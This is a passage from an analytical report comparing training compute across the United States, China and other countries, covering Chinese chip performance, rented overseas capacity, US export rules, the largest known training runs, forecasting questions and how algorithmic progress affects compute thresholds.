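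Rated speed also overstates what developers can get from Chinese chips. The 910C is rated at 76 per cent of the H100's speed, but DeepSeek measured about 60 per cent in its tests. Developers described Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90 per cent were trained on Western hardware. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

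Some Chinese companies now say they have overcome these problems. Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham examines whether this is plausible in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. The claim is plausible on compute alone, because even if the chips were only as fast as a 910B and ran at 20 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than K3's estimated total. But outsiders can't check whether so many Chinese chips worked together reliably for that long. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) quotes Alibaba's chief executive as saying the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. If those models perform well, they will be better evidence about Chinese hardware than any speed rating.

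### Capacity rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest part of ChinaTalk's estimate, and a count of the chips in China would miss all of them. Since a run counts towards its developer's home country, the analyst should add the rented chips to China's stock and subtract them from the stock of the country that hosts or owns them. This is difficult because the rental contracts are private. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would say.

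Estimates vary accordingly. Chips rented abroad make up 36 per cent of ChinaTalk's total. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 23 per cent for 2026, possibly rising to 32 per cent in 2027, with about two-thirds of the demand in South-East Asia. The article also reports that the investment firm Natixis linked 32 per cent of data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 per cent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an even looser upper limit for the whole world, estimating that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were available for anyone to rent.

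Chinese companies seem able to use this capacity for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The chips in a training run have to exchange data with one another constantly, but they don't need a fast connection to the developer's office. Distance therefore matters much less if the developer rents a whole cluster in one place than if it spreads one run over several countries. Moonshot trains abroad, according to a person with knowledge of its operations quoted by Reuters.

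The American rule of November 2026 targets this source by requiring licences above a limit of about 760 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined chips of linked data centres, so splitting them among several sites doesn't avoid it. Chips already in place can also need permission if a data centre starts using them for a restricted customer. In 90 days, 760 H100s at 35 per cent utilisation would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to pre-train K3.

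The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers must keep records of the checks that data centres make on their customers. These records could eventually give the US government a much better count than outsiders have of the computing capacity that Chinese customers rent. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that officials will decide case by case.

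If China lost all its rented capacity, ChinaTalk's total would fall to about 1.8 million H100e, and the national ceiling for a 90-day run would still be more than 200 times K3's compute. But the loss could be severe for Moonshot. VOA quotes the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. A national total doesn't show this difference, because it includes competitors' chips that Moonshot has no claim on.

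### Did the curbs delay Chinese models?

Reports that the new rule had delayed Chinese models come from a Reuters story of 26 November 2026, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two sources told Reuters that Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of them said that part of the reason was that American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The same person said that the chip rule *could* push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

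The rule also probably didn't cause the missed target, because it took effect on 19 November, a week before the story appeared, and operators already serving Chinese customers had 90 days to obtain licences. Suppliers may have cut Z.ai's capacity in advance, but Reuters doesn't report that.

According to Reuters' source, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The source thought the company's next large model, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027, and said that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. These claims are useful evidence that Moonshot considers compute a constraint, but the delay is a forecast. K4 was not late when the story appeared, and Moonshot was still looking for computing power in Europe.

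Some later articles made the link stronger. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites Reuters for the claim that Z.ai had delayed its models because it had less access to advanced chips. It also refers to a Bloomberg report on unused capacity in Asia, published as The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). In that report, the head of an American company that tracks computing prices says that data centres in the region were trying to sell American customers capacity intended for Chinese ones. This suggests that Chinese companies were losing access, although the report mentions no delayed models. The report also says that the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October, but prices were already falling before the rule.

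Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation would affect Chinese developers sooner than limits on rented computing, because they interfere with post-training. The limits would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models, he said. This fits the account of GLM-5.5. Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that Chinese developers are short of compute because of limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

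The November reports therefore show a real threat to future training runs, but they are only weak evidence that a lack of chips had already delayed a model. The evidence would be stronger if K4 fell behind schedule in 2027 while developers with enough domestic chips kept to theirs.

### What a count could miss

Some of the chips in a national total are not in use. Sales figures include chips that have not yet been installed, and by the end of 2025 companies had bought 4 million H100e that they had not started using. China may also have idle chips in data centres built before there was demand for them. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that the central government encourages local authorities to build somewhat ahead of demand, and that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres. Idle chips raise the ceiling on the size of a country's training runs without making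 any actual run larger. They could still matter in an emergency, if the state ordered their owners to lend them to one developer and the chips were similar enough to work together.

A developer may spread a run over several sites if no single site has enough chips, even though the sites have to exchange the changes each makes to the model and slower connections between them usually reduce utilisation. Such a run is harder to notice than one on a single large campus, and someone who looked only for enormous data centres could miss it. A count of the national stock includes chips wherever they are, but it would show only that the run was possible.

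A secret state project would be even harder to rule out. If a government gathered 100,000 H100e, it could perform 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, about 13 times K3's estimated compute. The chips would not stand out in ChinaTalk's count, because 100,000 H100e is less than 4 per cent of its total and far smaller than the uncertainty around that total. If they were H100s, they would need about 145 megawatts, which satellite images or power records might reveal, but that amount is not unusual for a data centre region. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. An observer who found the right building would still need other evidence to know what the chips were doing.

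The possibility of hiding such a run is not evidence that one has taken place. A secret project would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them, and it would need engineers who know how to train frontier models, most of whom work for those companies. The same uncertainty applies to the United States, where the stock of chips is larger and 100,000 H100e would be even easier to overlook. Comparisons of the largest *known* runs cover only those that companies have disclosed or outsiders have estimated, and a government could probably keep a run of this size out of them.

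## How large are the biggest training runs in the United States, China and elsewhere?

The largest training run with a published estimate is the one for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. The highest estimate for a Chinese model is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fourteenth as much, for GLM-4-Plus from Z.ai.

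### The largest known runs

The table gives the largest estimates of training compute as of November 2026. It has several rows each for the United States and China, because a country's largest run can come from one unusual company.

| Country | Model (developer) | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, June 2026 | Speculative |
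| United States | Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Likely |
| United States | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Speculative |
| United States | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, June 2026 | Speculative |
| United States and United Kingdom | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Low-precision |
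| China | GLM-4-Plus (Z.ai) | 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Low-precision |
| China | Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | High-precision |
| China | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | About 2 × 10^25 | Operation count with a guessed number of tokens | Plausibly 1 to 4 × 10^25 |
| China | Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, June 2026 | Speculative |
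| China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Epoch AI, June 2026 | Likely |
| France | Mistral Large 2 (Mistral AI) | 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Low-precision |
| Saudi Arabia | Metabrain (Aramco) | 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Low-precision |

The confidence labels come from two scales. In its database, Epoch AI calls an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. The labels "high-precision" and "low-precision" come from its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which gives no error ranges for them.

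Taken literally, Grok 4's label covers a range from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, but both ends are unlikely. The upper end is almost nine times what all the chips xAI had at the end of 2025 could have performed in 90 days. The lower end would make Grok 4's run about a twentieth the size of Grok-3's, and xAI is unlikely to have cut compute that sharply for its next flagship model.

The evidence for Grok-3 is better because Epoch AI could base its estimate on the training time of a known cluster, which its table *Compute-intensive models* puts at 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI still lowered the estimate from 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 to 3.5 × 10^26 by the end of the year, and it labels the later figure "likely".

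The size of the American lead depends on which runs one compares. The estimate for Grok 4 is 14 times that for GLM-4-Plus, 20 times that for Doubao-pro and 25 times the central estimate for K3. Excluding xAI's models, the largest American estimate is for Claude Opus 4, at about four times that for GLM-4-Plus. Both figures in this last comparison are uncertain. Epoch AI thinks Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range based mostly on its being a larger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figure for GLM-4-Plus comes from benchmark scores, a method that overestimated the compute of all three Chinese models in Epoch AI's check. Doubao-pro is a safer choice for the largest Chinese run because its figure comes from its parameters and training text.

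A country's largest run also may not have produced its best model. Epoch AI's April 2026 newsletter essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that Grok-3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size, and that Doubao-pro may be too. A developer's newest model may not have used the most compute either. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training. Yet Epoch AI's published figures are 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 figure, which it imputed from benchmark scores, is presumably too low.

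### Has any run passed 10^27 FLOP?

Neither Epoch AI nor any developer appears to have confirmed a training run of 10^27 FLOP, so claims that American models passed that mark in 2026 are unverified. Epoch AI's June 2026 table has no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other leading American models from that year. Grok 4's training run is the largest known partly because outsiders have so little information about the compute used for later models.

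The best-documented candidate for the largest training run is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it trained the model in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors used as AI chips) in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Nvidia's chief executive giving a similar number, but describes it as a count of server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so this would mean more than 7 million GPUs. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said explicitly that this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

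The hardware method gives a rough idea of the run's size. Suppose that OpenAI used 100,000 of the fastest Blackwell chips, with a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, at 35 per cent utilisation. In 90 days they would perform

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The chips would reach 10^27 after about 130 days. OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted, so the number of chips alone is not enough to tell whether Astra is above or below 10^27.

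Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a 10^27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 GPUs. The estimate presumably refers to H100s, which the article calls the mainline chip of the day. At their rated speeds, 100,000 of the fastest Blackwells equal about 250,000 H100s, so the estimate probably doesn't rule Astra out.

A *New York Times* article of October 2026 put Astra's training at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations, according to a post in the newsletter *AI* (Parekh 2026). The article put GPT-1's 2018 training at 18 quintillion, and Parekh describes the increase as fifty million times, which implies about 9 × 10^26 for Astra. That would fit 100,000 Blackwell GPUs running for about four months. If the figure is right, Astra's run was almost twice the size of Grok 4's.

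It would also mean that the largest runs have grown more slowly than before. At the long-term rate of 5x a year, the largest run would have grown from Grok 4's size in July 2025 to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in September 2026. However, Grok 4 may have been ahead of the trend when it was released, which would have made some slowing likely.

### How fast have Chinese runs grown?

Epoch AI compared the growth of Chinese and other training runs using data up to 7 January 2025. It started with 2,233 models with both a release date and a compute figure, of which 485 came from China. In each group, it kept the models that were among the ten largest to date when they appeared. It then removed all but the language and multimodal models, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. The 11 compute figures that it imputed from benchmark scores hardly changed the result.

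The training compute of the leading Chinese models had grown by 2.9x a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8x a year for models from elsewhere. At 2.9x a year, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level that the others had reached in January 2025.

Those two numbers imply a compute ratio between the groups. If the followers' compute grows 2.9-fold each year and they need two years to reach the leaders' present level, the leaders must now have about 8 times as much (2.9^2). This ratio compares the trend lines for two groups of large models, so it can differ from the ratio between the two largest single runs.

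The leaders' compute would keep growing, so the two-year figure does not mean that China would catch up in two years. On the same trends, the leaders would have 4.8^2, or about 23, times as much compute as the Chinese developers by January 2027.

These results depend on how one fits the trend. Epoch AI tried straight lines, lines with a bend and lines with a sudden jump. It compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that is better for a closer fit and worse for extra parameters. When two scores were nearly equal, it chose the line that better predicted data left out of the fit, or the simpler line if both predicted about equally well. Using the score alone would have given growth rates of 3.5x a year for China and 4.3x for the rest. Using only the largest model at each date, instead of the ten largest, gives a third pair of growth rates.

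| Method | Growth in China, per year | Growth elsewhere, per year | Resulting growth of the compute ratio, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest, published fit | 2.9x | 4.8x | 1.66x |
| Ten largest, best score alone | 3.5x | 4.3x | 1.23x |
| Largest model only | 3.1x | 4.2x | 1.35x |

With the second fit, China would have needed about 1.5 years to reach the others' January 2025 level, which implies a starting ratio between 6 and 7. By January 2027 the ratio would be about 10, less than half the ratio the published fit implies. The gap grows under all three methods, but it would double in less than a year and a half under the first and in more than three years under the second. The evidence that the gap was widening is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how fast it was widening.

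The study also has limits unrelated to the choice of trend line. Epoch AI made a special effort to find Chinese models but acknowledges that its coverage of them may still be worse. The comparison group includes every country except China, not just the United States. The data end six weeks before xAI released Grok-3, which was far larger than any model in the Chinese group.

According to Epoch AI's essay, the gap in training compute had grown by April 2026, "though not dramatically". All three rows of the table are compatible with this, since even the fastest growth would have less than doubled the ratio in 15 months. The essay also makes a weak guess that the gap in companies' total compute, which covers experiments and serving customers as well as training, had hardly changed. It describes total compute as the better guide to who can compete, but says there are not enough data on it. It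 does report that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

The known Chinese record has not risen since the study. Growth of 2.9x a year would raise it in two years from Doubao-pro's 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to about 2 × 10^26, ten times the central estimate for Kimi K3. Chinese runs may have stopped growing, but K3 may well not be the largest. Epoch AI's June 2026 table has no compute figure for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max or Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and both companies had already trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP.

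DeepSeek provides a cleaner test because Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of its successive models. The estimates rise from 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026, or about 2.2x a year. That is slower than any of the fitted trends for China, but DeepSeek is only one company, and the V4-Pro estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10.

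### Europe and other countries

Very few countries outside the United States and China have produced a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Of the 33 such models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 26 came from companies with US headquarters or US parent companies, four from China, two from France and one from Saudi Arabia.

Europe does better in counts that include smaller models, because its developers have trained many models of moderate size but hardly any that approach the largest in training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* classes a model as large-scale if its training used at least 10^23 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. It attributes 45 such models to the European Union and 41 to the United Kingdom. The United States accounts for over half of the world's total and China for a quarter.

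The largest French training run on record is Mistral Large 2, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as the estimates for GPT-4 and K3. Epoch AI estimated the figure from details of Mistral's previous model, its training cluster and benchmark scores. Mistral has since released other models, but Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, so the French row of the table may be as out of date as the American ones.

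The Saudi oil company Aramco is on the list with Metabrain, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A single run of that size shows that a company with enough money can pass the threshold, but it is little evidence of whether the country has developers who can stay near the frontier.

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of each year's notable models by country. The United States and China now account for nearly all of it. The totals omit models for which Epoch AI gives no compute estimate. This probably understates the American share for 2026, because the omitted models include most of the leading American ones.

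### Which country does a run belong to?

Epoch AI assigns each training run to the country where the developer has its headquarters, but the chips may be in another country. It estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Counting runs by chip location would credit the host country with any model that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trains abroad. Funding can also come from another country. Mistral has its headquarters in Paris, but its investors include American venture capital firms.

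The location of a company's headquarters is usually the best guide to which country's engineers made a model and which government can regulate the company. The most important ambiguous case is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by the American company Alphabet. Epoch AI's table from the end of 2025 labels DeepMind's models as both American and British, while the June 2026 table labels them as American only. The United Kingdom's largest run is Gemini 1.0 Ultra if DeepMind's models count as British, and a far smaller run if they don't. Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than any estimate for a Chinese model.

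Analysts also differ in how they count models attributed to two countries. In its trend study, Epoch AI counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in China. Poleg divides the compute equally among the countries involved. If Google DeepMind trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and it was labeled both American and British, Epoch AI's rule, applied to Britain, would count all 10^27 FLOP as British, while Poleg's would assign 5 × 10^26 FLOP to each country.

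The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters how likely American developers and, separately, other developers are to carry out a run of at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. The organisers filter Epoch AI's database for American models, whose country "is exactly" the United States, and for other models, whose countries include "none of" the United States. This third rule would leave a model labelled as both American and British in neither group. Epoch AI's newer label for Google DeepMind removes the problem for that company, but a joint project between developers in two countries could bring it back.

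The question also depends heavily on Epoch AI's judgement. The organisers use the developer's own statement if there is one, and otherwise Epoch AI's estimate, whatever its confidence rating. A "speculative" figure of 10^27, which could be wrong by a factor of 30, would settle the question just as a published total would. If a model is released with no information about its compute, the organisers wait for Epoch AI to publish an estimate. Astra could therefore have passed 10^27 without the question being settled, and a final figure of 9 × 10^26 would not count.

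The organisers will cancel the question if new information shows that a model released before the question opened in September 2025 had already used 10^27 FLOP. They would cancel it, for example, if OpenAI confirmed the outside estimate of 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5 that Mertens and colleagues used.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives the December 2025 consensus as 81 per cent for an American developer and 55 per cent for a developer elsewhere. No later consensus seems to be publicly available. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because both events can happen. Reports about Astra since then make the American figure look reasonable, perhaps even low.

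The 55 per cent forecast is harder to justify, and it looks too high given the evidence that has appeared since. A Chinese developer would need 50 times the compute estimated for K3, which would take more than three years at growth of 2.9x or even 3.5x a year. China has enough chips in principle, since about 13 per cent of the stock that ChinaTalk counted could finish such a run in 90 days. But one developer would have to gather that many while the new American rule is making rented chips harder to get. Forecasters may have expected a large unannounced run or a generous estimate from Epoch AI.

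## What happens to the indicator when algorithms and data improve?

Kimi K3's pre-training used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model more than three years older. But K3 is much more capable, because developers spent those years finding better network designs, training methods and data. Analysts have to allow for these improvements when comparing runs from different years, and when comparing countries they also have to ask whether developers in both have made them.

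### Effective compute

Researchers make this allowance with a simple product:

effective compute = C × A

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in a chosen base year. If a new method needs half as much compute as the base-year method to reach the same performance, A is 2, and a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method counts as 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Researchers can't measure A directly, so they compare how much compute models needed in different years to reach the same level of performance, and treat the fall as growth in A. If the requirement drops from 9 × 10^24 FLOP to 3 × 10^24 in a year, A has tripled. Better data also lowers the requirement, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the growth "software progress" and describes the common name, "algorithmic progress", as a bit of a misnomer.

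For K3, the result depends heavily on how fast A grows. Suppose Moonshot's methods in July 2026 were ahead of OpenAI's in March 2023 by as much as the field advanced on average between those dates. At 3x a year, A would have grown about 39-fold, and matching K3's run with GPT-4's methods would take about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. At 6x a year, it would take about 8 × 10^27. This tenfold difference is larger than the uncertainty about K3's compute.

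### How fast the compute requirement falls

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that other researchers or they themselves had tested on predicting text from Wikipedia or Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They then fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law in which each parameter and each token becomes more useful over time:

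N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since the base year, and g_N and g_D are rates of improvement. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate g_N + g_D. About 90 versions of the model were compared by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x.

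Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used capability scores instead, from the same method that produces the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(C) + b

where k is the gain from more compute with an unchanged recipe and b is the quality of the recipe. To separate the two, they needed models that differed only in size, and found enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute requirement fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the first two Llama generations on their own gave 5x and 4x, and Llama 3.1 gave 20x. Including the statistical error, the range runs from 1x, which would mean no progress at all, to 50x.

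The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of 57 a year in an average that gave some levels more weight, based on his own judgement.

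| Estimate | Performance measured by | Fall in compute needed per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | About 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | About 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI, 2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 16x or 57x | 2x to 200x (forecast for the next year) |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, while the later ones include some gains from post-training. Reasoning models in particular score much higher with little extra training compute, but they use more computation on each answer, which none of these estimates includes.

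Scher also measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute other developers need to reach a level of capability falls once somebody has reached it. These developers know that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the first developer did it, and can train on the stronger model's outputs. None of this helps the leader reach a new level. In 2025, Ho and colleagues tried to measure progress at the frontier, and left out models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Catch-up rates are useful for estimating how soon a Chinese developer could match last year's best American model, but the frontier rate is a better guide to how fast the leaders are improving.

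The data are also thin. Scher's line for a score of 45 fell almost 30,000x a year, while his line for a score of 50, which rests on two models, fell only 2.1x. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Projected over a year, that would be an improvement of 5^12, or more than 200 million times, but it probably shows only that Grok 4 was inefficient.

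A reader commenting on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both widely considered inefficient, had driven the result. Scher removed them and still got 16x for the median and 44x for the weighted average, and the reader withdrew the claim. Two other objections remained unanswered: developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift part of the compute to inference. Even so, the reader's own forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13x in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

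All these methods share a more basic problem, which is that developers with the most compute may also have the best algorithms. A statistical model that assumes all developers have equally good algorithms will then attribute some of the benefit of better algorithms to compute, and so underestimate algorithmic progress. If developers with little compute have the better algorithms, the model will overestimate it. Epoch AI cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that true progress could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

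Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known figures of 3x to 4x a year and argues that two describe the cost of training a model, while the third describes the cost of running one.

It still seems likely that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020 and scored far higher on MMLU. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI calculates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Its best guess for all kinds of training together is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

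The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much past progress came from compute. The 2024 study attributes 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in text prediction to larger runs. In the 2025 study, frontier models gained 0.55 points a year, of which about 0.30 came from better recipes and less than half from compute. Mertens and colleagues, using MMLU-Pro, attributed 80 to 90 per cent of progress to compute. If k in the 2025 study is too low, the study credits better recipes with gains that came from larger runs.

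### What happens to a fixed threshold

If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, a capability that takes C_0 today will take C_0/g^t after t years. Here is the calculation for a capability that first takes 10^27 FLOP:

| Fall per year | Compute needed two years later (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 3x | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 6x | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 16x | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| 60x | 2.8 × 10^23 |

If efficiency improves 3x a year, a developer two years from now would need about five times K3's estimated compute to match a model trained today with 10^27 FLOP. At 6x a year, a run only slightly larger than K3's would be enough. At the two catch-up rates, the compute needed would fall below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

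The EU threshold may already have eroded in this way. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under the threshold, while GPT-4, from 2023, is above it. CAISI judged DeepSeek-V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. The compute estimate is rough, and the EU also counts post-training, so the model may be over the threshold. Even so, a model can apparently be close to the current frontier with less compute than the best models of 2023 used.

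The table can't be extended indefinitely. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that their results are not good evidence that a developer could use every modern method to match a very large model with an extremely small one. Their trend implies an improvement of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023, but they never observed a 10,000x improvement in their data.

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, used such trends to argue against compute thresholds in general in her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models keep overtaking older, larger ones, and developers can improve a model through better data, fine-tuning or more computation per answer without a larger training run. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities will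 appear at which scale, so governments have little basis for setting a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. She concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk, and recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this. The filter that Pistillo and colleagues describe can work even if compute only loosely tracks danger, as long as the models it misses are mostly harmless. This becomes less likely as small training runs produce more capable models.

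Updating the threshold, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, is also difficult, because regulators with different aims would have to move it in opposite directions, and no single number can serve both aims for long. A regulator worried about one particular ability, such as help with making a weapon, would have to lower the threshold as that ability takes less compute to produce. A regulator looking for abilities that no model has had before would have to raise it as the largest runs grow. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3x a year and the largest runs grow 5x a year, the ratio between the two thresholds would grow 225-fold in two years.

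Hooker's criticism is weaker when compute is used to compare countries at the same date. An analyst can make that comparison without knowing what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do, as long as developers in both countries get similar results from the same compute or the analyst knows how much their results differ.

### Shared and one-sided progress

The ratio of effective compute between two countries' largest runs is

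(C_1 / C_2) × (A_1 / A_2)

Grok 4's estimated training compute is about 25 times that of Moonshot's K3. If developers in both countries adopt a method that triples algorithmic efficiency, the ratio of effective compute stays at 25. Reaching a given capability then takes a third as much compute, so every absolute threshold is out of date, but the ranking hasn't changed. The ratio falls to about 8 if only Moonshot has the method and rises to 75 if only xAI has it.

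Epoch AI makes the same point about companies, noting that a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold when both sides benefit equally from a new technique. An analyst therefore can't judge whether compute is a good indicator of relative capability from the rate of algorithmic progress alone, however high it is. The analyst also needs to know how much of that progress one side has and the other lacks.

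A delay in the spread of algorithmic improvements has the same effect as keeping some of them secret. Suppose Chinese developers use every American improvement, but six months later. American developers would then lead in algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 1.7 if efficiency grows 3x a year, and by a factor of 3.2 if it grows 10x a year. The compute ratio would understate the American lead by the same factor. If the best ideas came from China first and reached American developers six months later, the ratio would overstate the American lead by that factor.

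### When a shared method helps the larger developer more

The calculation so far assumes that a new method multiplies every run by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with up to 29 million parameters. They removed modern improvements from the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute the older version needed. Most of the changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch to the Transformer from the earlier LSTM design, gave a total of 21.7x, but the measured total was 7.9x.

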